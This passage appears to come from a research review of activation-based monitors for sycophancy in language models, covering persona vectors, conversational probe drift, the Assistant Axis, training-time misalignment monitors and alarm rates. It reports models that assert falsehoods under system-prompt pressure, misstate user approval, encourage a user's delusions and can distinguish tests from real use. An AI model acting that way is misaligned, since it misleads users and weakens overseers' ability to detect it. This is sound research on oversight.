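Much of the work on monitoring traits builds on persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method, as Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, starts with two instructions. One calls for the trait, such as agreeing with users whether or not they are right, and the other calls for its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both. A judge model then scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep only the replies that pass on both. The difference between the average activations over the two sets of replies is the persona vector, which gives a score for any later reply:

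> trait score = (average activation · persona vector) ÷ length of persona vector

A rising score during a conversation suggests that the model is moving towards the trait. Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning shows whether training has shifted the model. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) credits Chen's team with both uses, and with flagging training data likely to cause unwanted shifts. It adds that the method needs access to a model's activations, which customers of closed commercial models don't have.

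Like other sycophancy directions, a vector built this way can at best show that a model is deferring, not how easily an argument could persuade it.

### Within a conversation

Some directions change their meaning within a few turns. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Some of the training prompts declared an "opposite day" on which the model should give wrong answers, so that the probe would not just track whichever answer the prompt called for. They then replayed a conversation in which a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. At each turn, they compared the probe's scores for the two answers to every question:

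> margin = sum over questions of (score of factual answer − score of non-factual answer)

The margin stayed positive throughout for general science questions but turned negative for questions about chakras, so the probe now rated the false answers as factual. Gemma's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general facts.

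The probe still tracked something real, but a lie detector built on it would have missed the model's falsehoods just as the model began asserting them. A probe for capitulation might have the same weakness. If a user gradually persuades a model, the model may come to represent the user's claim as factual, and the probe may then no longer detect agreement with that claim as capitulation.

When Gemma processed a scripted debate between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing, without any deeper change in what it knows. Stories that were plainly fiction had much less effect. In some conversations, steering along the same direction had opposite effects on behaviour at different points.

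The shifts were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and slight in the 4-billion-parameter one. Most sycophancy probes come from models of that size or smaller, so a direction that is stable in those models may not be stable in larger ones. But Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, and their directions represented factuality and ethics rather than sycophancy.

### Drift along the Assistant Axis

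Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured something broader than a single trait, namely how far a model has moved from the helpful character its developers trained it to play. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under instructions to play each of 275 roles, such as gamer or oracle, and a judge model checked whether it had really taken on the role. Averaging the activations over the replies that passed gave a vector for each role. The axis is then a difference in means:

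> Assistant Axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

Lu and colleagues also found the direction along which the role vectors varied most. At the middle layer, its cosine with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in every model. The roles fell in much the same order along this direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, so the Assistant Axis seems to reflect a real and shared feature of how these models represent characters.

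To measure drift, the researchers averaged the model's activations over each reply and projected the average onto the axis. Three other models played the users, in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models close to their default character. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved them well away from it. The messages with the largest effect pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, requested a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional distress.

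Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's most recent message. The content of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These results point mostly to quick changes rather than the slow accumulation that "drift" suggests. Like the direction for choosing between context and memory, the axis seems to hold a temporary state that the prompt sets.

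Some models drift substantially out of character when used as agents in long coding sessions, according to *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark covering 23 frontier models from 10 organisations. Some drifted almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one barely changed. The sessions could run to hundreds of steps, and the benchmark scored the models' written output rather than their activations, so its results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues.

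Distance from the assistant does not measure persuadability. In Gemma, the roles least like the default assistant include both the fool, who might believe anything, and the zealot, who might reject all evidence against its cause, yet both would count as drift. Lu and colleagues similarly found that the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon complied with harmful requests more often. Across all roles, position on the axis accounted for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation in harmful replies on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52).

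*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* found that Llama 3.1 8B was sycophantic far more often as the default assistant than as the average character. The default assistant is therefore not a neutral starting point, and drifting away from it could make a model less deferential.

Keeping a model near the assistant end of the axis seems to curb some extreme deference. Lu and colleagues set a floor along the axis and raised the model's activations whenever they fell below it. In one conversation, the unmodified Qwen told a user with growing delusions about AI that they were a pioneer of a new kind of mind. With the floor in place, it hedged and stopped encouraging the user. The floor also cut harmful replies to role-playing attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. None of these tests shows whether the model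 would still accept a good correction, or whether the weight it gives to evidence changes along the axis.

### Through further training

A sycophancy direction appears very early in training and lasts a long time. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for sycophancy and three other traits from 17 checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-3 7B, taken at different stages of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may have existed earlier, but the method only works on a model that can already write coherently. A second model, Apertus 8B, had a usable sycophancy direction at its earliest available checkpoint, 1.4 per cent of the way through pretraining.

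Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished OLMo-3 chat model towards sycophancy. During post-training, direct preference optimisation weakened this effect. The supervised fine-tuning before it had not, and the reinforcement learning after it weakened the effect little further. But the directions changed during pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end of pretraining, although the sycophancy vector moved less than the other three. When asked to be sycophantic, OLMo-3 also became less likely to avoid problems in what the user had said as pretraining went on, but this change did not recur in Apertus.

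This is good evidence of persistence, but the experiment tested steering, whereas a monitor has to read a direction. A direction can work for one and not the other. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), probes for the digits carried in arithmetic stayed about equally accurate across differently trained versions of a model, but steering along the probes' directions failed to change the carries correctly.

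A direction can also stay nearly the same while the scores along it change. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fine-tuned a model to play 30 characters and trained a new truth probe on each version. The new probes had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original, and in the version trained to play Darwin, the old and new probes ranked 14,400 statements almost identically (correlation 0.99). But the original probe's average score fell from −0.89 before fine-tuning to −1.24 after. Part of that fall may reflect a real change in the model. Either way, the average statement would cross any alarm threshold set between those two values.

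An earlier safety change can lose much of its effect while remaining almost intact in the weights, so checking the weights can't replace testing the model's behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering directly into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning removed 69 per cent of the effect of steering that suppressed refusals, while reversing only about 0.4 per cent of the change to the weights. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed 2 per cent of the effect.

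*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of trait directions as monitors during training. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads far beyond the narrow data that caused it, as when a model trained on bad medical advice gives dangerous answers to unrelated questions. The researchers extracted seven directions, including one for sycophancy, from each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A statistical model used these shifts to predict the rate of harmful replies, and the monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate exceeded 6 per cent.

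| Monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | False alarms at safe checkpoints (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Total change in activations | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |

With a simple linear model, the seven directions had an AUROC of 0.936, about the same as the single persona vector's 0.939. The seven directions look far better in the top row, but there they use a flexible model while the persona vector uses the linear one. Sycophancy does not seem to have been essential, since a monitor using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions.

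The monitor rarely gave early warning. Of 24 training runs that turned dangerous, it flagged four before the behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. It also needed recalibration when conditions changed. It missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints when training updated all the weights instead of a small add-on. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and 16.4 per cent after recalibration on that model's own data. Even recalibration did not make it reliable for models that were already misaligned when training began.

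### On new topics and in new settings

Sycophancy that a model learns on one topic spreads readily to others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then counted sycophantic replies on other topics. The two rates fell close to a straight line once the researchers had converted them with Φ⁻¹, which turns a probability into a distance in standard deviations:

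> Φ⁻¹(rate on new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on training topic)

For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so a model that was sycophantic in 30 per cent of its legal answers would be sycophantic in about 30 per cent of its financial ones. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth's rates with a median R² of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for unsafe advice. Training only the last few layers made unsafe advice spread less but had little effect on sycophancy. Someone checking whether fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic could therefore learn a lot from a behavioural test on one topic.

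Results for probes are less uniform. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tested them on five sycophancy datasets with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B. The datasets fell into two clusters. A probe trained on one dataset worked well on others in its cluster but poorly on those in the other cluster.

To improve this, they had the models play five sycophantic characters, such as a yes-man and a flatterer, and five others, such as a critic and a sceptic. They found the three directions along which the resulting vectors varied most, then trained new probes using only each activation's position along those directions. With so few inputs, a probe has far fewer chances to fit accidental patterns. The new probes transferred better between the clusters but sometimes did worse on the dataset they were trained on, presumably because the three directions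 leave out details specific to it. The test sets contained only 22 to 40 examples. With 40 examples, an AUROC of 0.70 has a margin of error of roughly ±0.16, so individual gains are uncertain even if the overall pattern holds.

Sycophantic behaviour can spread evenly across topics even if probes transfer unevenly between datasets. Mukherjee and colleagues changed the topic but kept the same kind of sycophancy, while Mahadik and Skapars's datasets cover different kinds, including emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. A monitor may therefore need separate probes for different kinds of sycophancy more than for different topics, such as law and medicine.

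### How many alarms would be right?

Even a probe that never lost its meaning would raise many false alarms if yielding were rare. Suppose a model yields in 5 per cent of exchanges, and a probe catches 80 per cent of these but also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of the others. In 1,000 exchanges, the results would be:

| | Model yields | Model does not yield | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
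| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms, about 30 per cent, are right. In general, if b is the rate of yielding, h the share of yielding that the probe catches and f its false-alarm rate:

> share of alarms that are right = (b × h) ÷ (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on b, the share of checkpoints that are dangerous. In Nghiem and colleagues' data, 46 per cent of checkpoints were dangerous, and 77 per cent of the persona vector's alarms were correct. If only 5 per cent had been dangerous, 17 per cent of its alarms would have been correct at the same error rates. For the seven directions, the share of correct alarms would have fallen from 98 to 72 per cent.

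The probe in the example is also better than the probes used to predict yielding. It catches 80 per cent of cases with 10 per cent false alarms, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93 if its scores follow two normal curves of equal width. Baez and colleagues' probes came close to that or exceeded it, but they were applied to finished replies, when a grader could read the text instead. The best probe that Aamir and Bin Adil applied before the reply had an AUROC of 0.778, in Qwen2.5 7B. On the same assumption, it would catch 42 per cent of the yielding with 10 per cent false alarms, and 18 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

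Testing a model's behaviour is a simpler way to find out how often it yields. An engineer could object to the model's correct answers in 1,000 test conversations and grade what it does next. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the result will usually fall within 1.4 points of it, apart from grading errors. Counting the probe's alarms is much less informative. If yielding doubled to 10 per cent, alarms would rise only from 13.5 to 17.0 per cent of exchanges. A small shift in scores after fine-tuning could cause the same rise without any change in behaviour, by raising the false-alarm rate from 10 to 13.7 per cent.

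A probe is more useful for choosing which exchanges to examine. Grading the 135 flagged exchanges would find 40 of the 50 cases of yielding, while grading 135 at random would find about seven. Since a probe takes little compute, it is worth running on large volumes of real conversations, as long as someone regularly grades a sample of the unflagged exchanges to check that it still works.

### What Anthropic measures in its own models

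Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, bases its sycophancy results on behaviour, although developers can read the activations of their largest models. Other AI models investigated each configuration about 4,100 times, and the audit scored the conversations for "excessive praise, agreement, or contrition", among other things. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models. A separate score covered character drift, which the card defines as the loss of desirable traits during very long interactions. Neither score measures how the model responds to good evidence.

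Another test in the card, called MASK, is closer to measuring rigidity. It first elicits the model's belief, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure from a user or a system prompt. Mythos 5.1 was less honest on this test than other recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts that told it to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked. Its written reasoning still identified such claims as false, so the pressure had changed what it said without persuading it. Mythos 5.1 thus improved on sycophancy but got worse at standing by its beliefs, and a single score for deference would not have shown both changes.

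Anthropic did examine the model's activations, but to investigate conversations that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, most of them from an early version of the model. It used a natural language autoencoder, which translates an activation into a description in words. An AI investigator looked for places where the internal state differed from what the model had written. In some, the model left out a caveat that it internally treated as important. In others, it represented the user as having approved an action when the user had not. These findings could help explain particular failures, but they come from selected conversations, so they don't measure how common such failures are. The method also doesn't measure activations along a fixed sycophancy direction.

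Researchers can clearly extract such directions from large models. Anthropic found 171 "emotion vectors" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by having it write stories about characters who felt each emotion, then recording its activations as it processed the stories. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts. A sycophancy or persuadability score could use much the same methods.

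A monitor built on these directions would be especially useful if models behaved differently in tests than in real use. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but also that its internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. A model that can tell the two apart might hold firm in tests and still yield to customers. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects of this awareness on behaviour, but if they grew, behavioural tests would become less trustworthy and probes run on real conversations more valuable.
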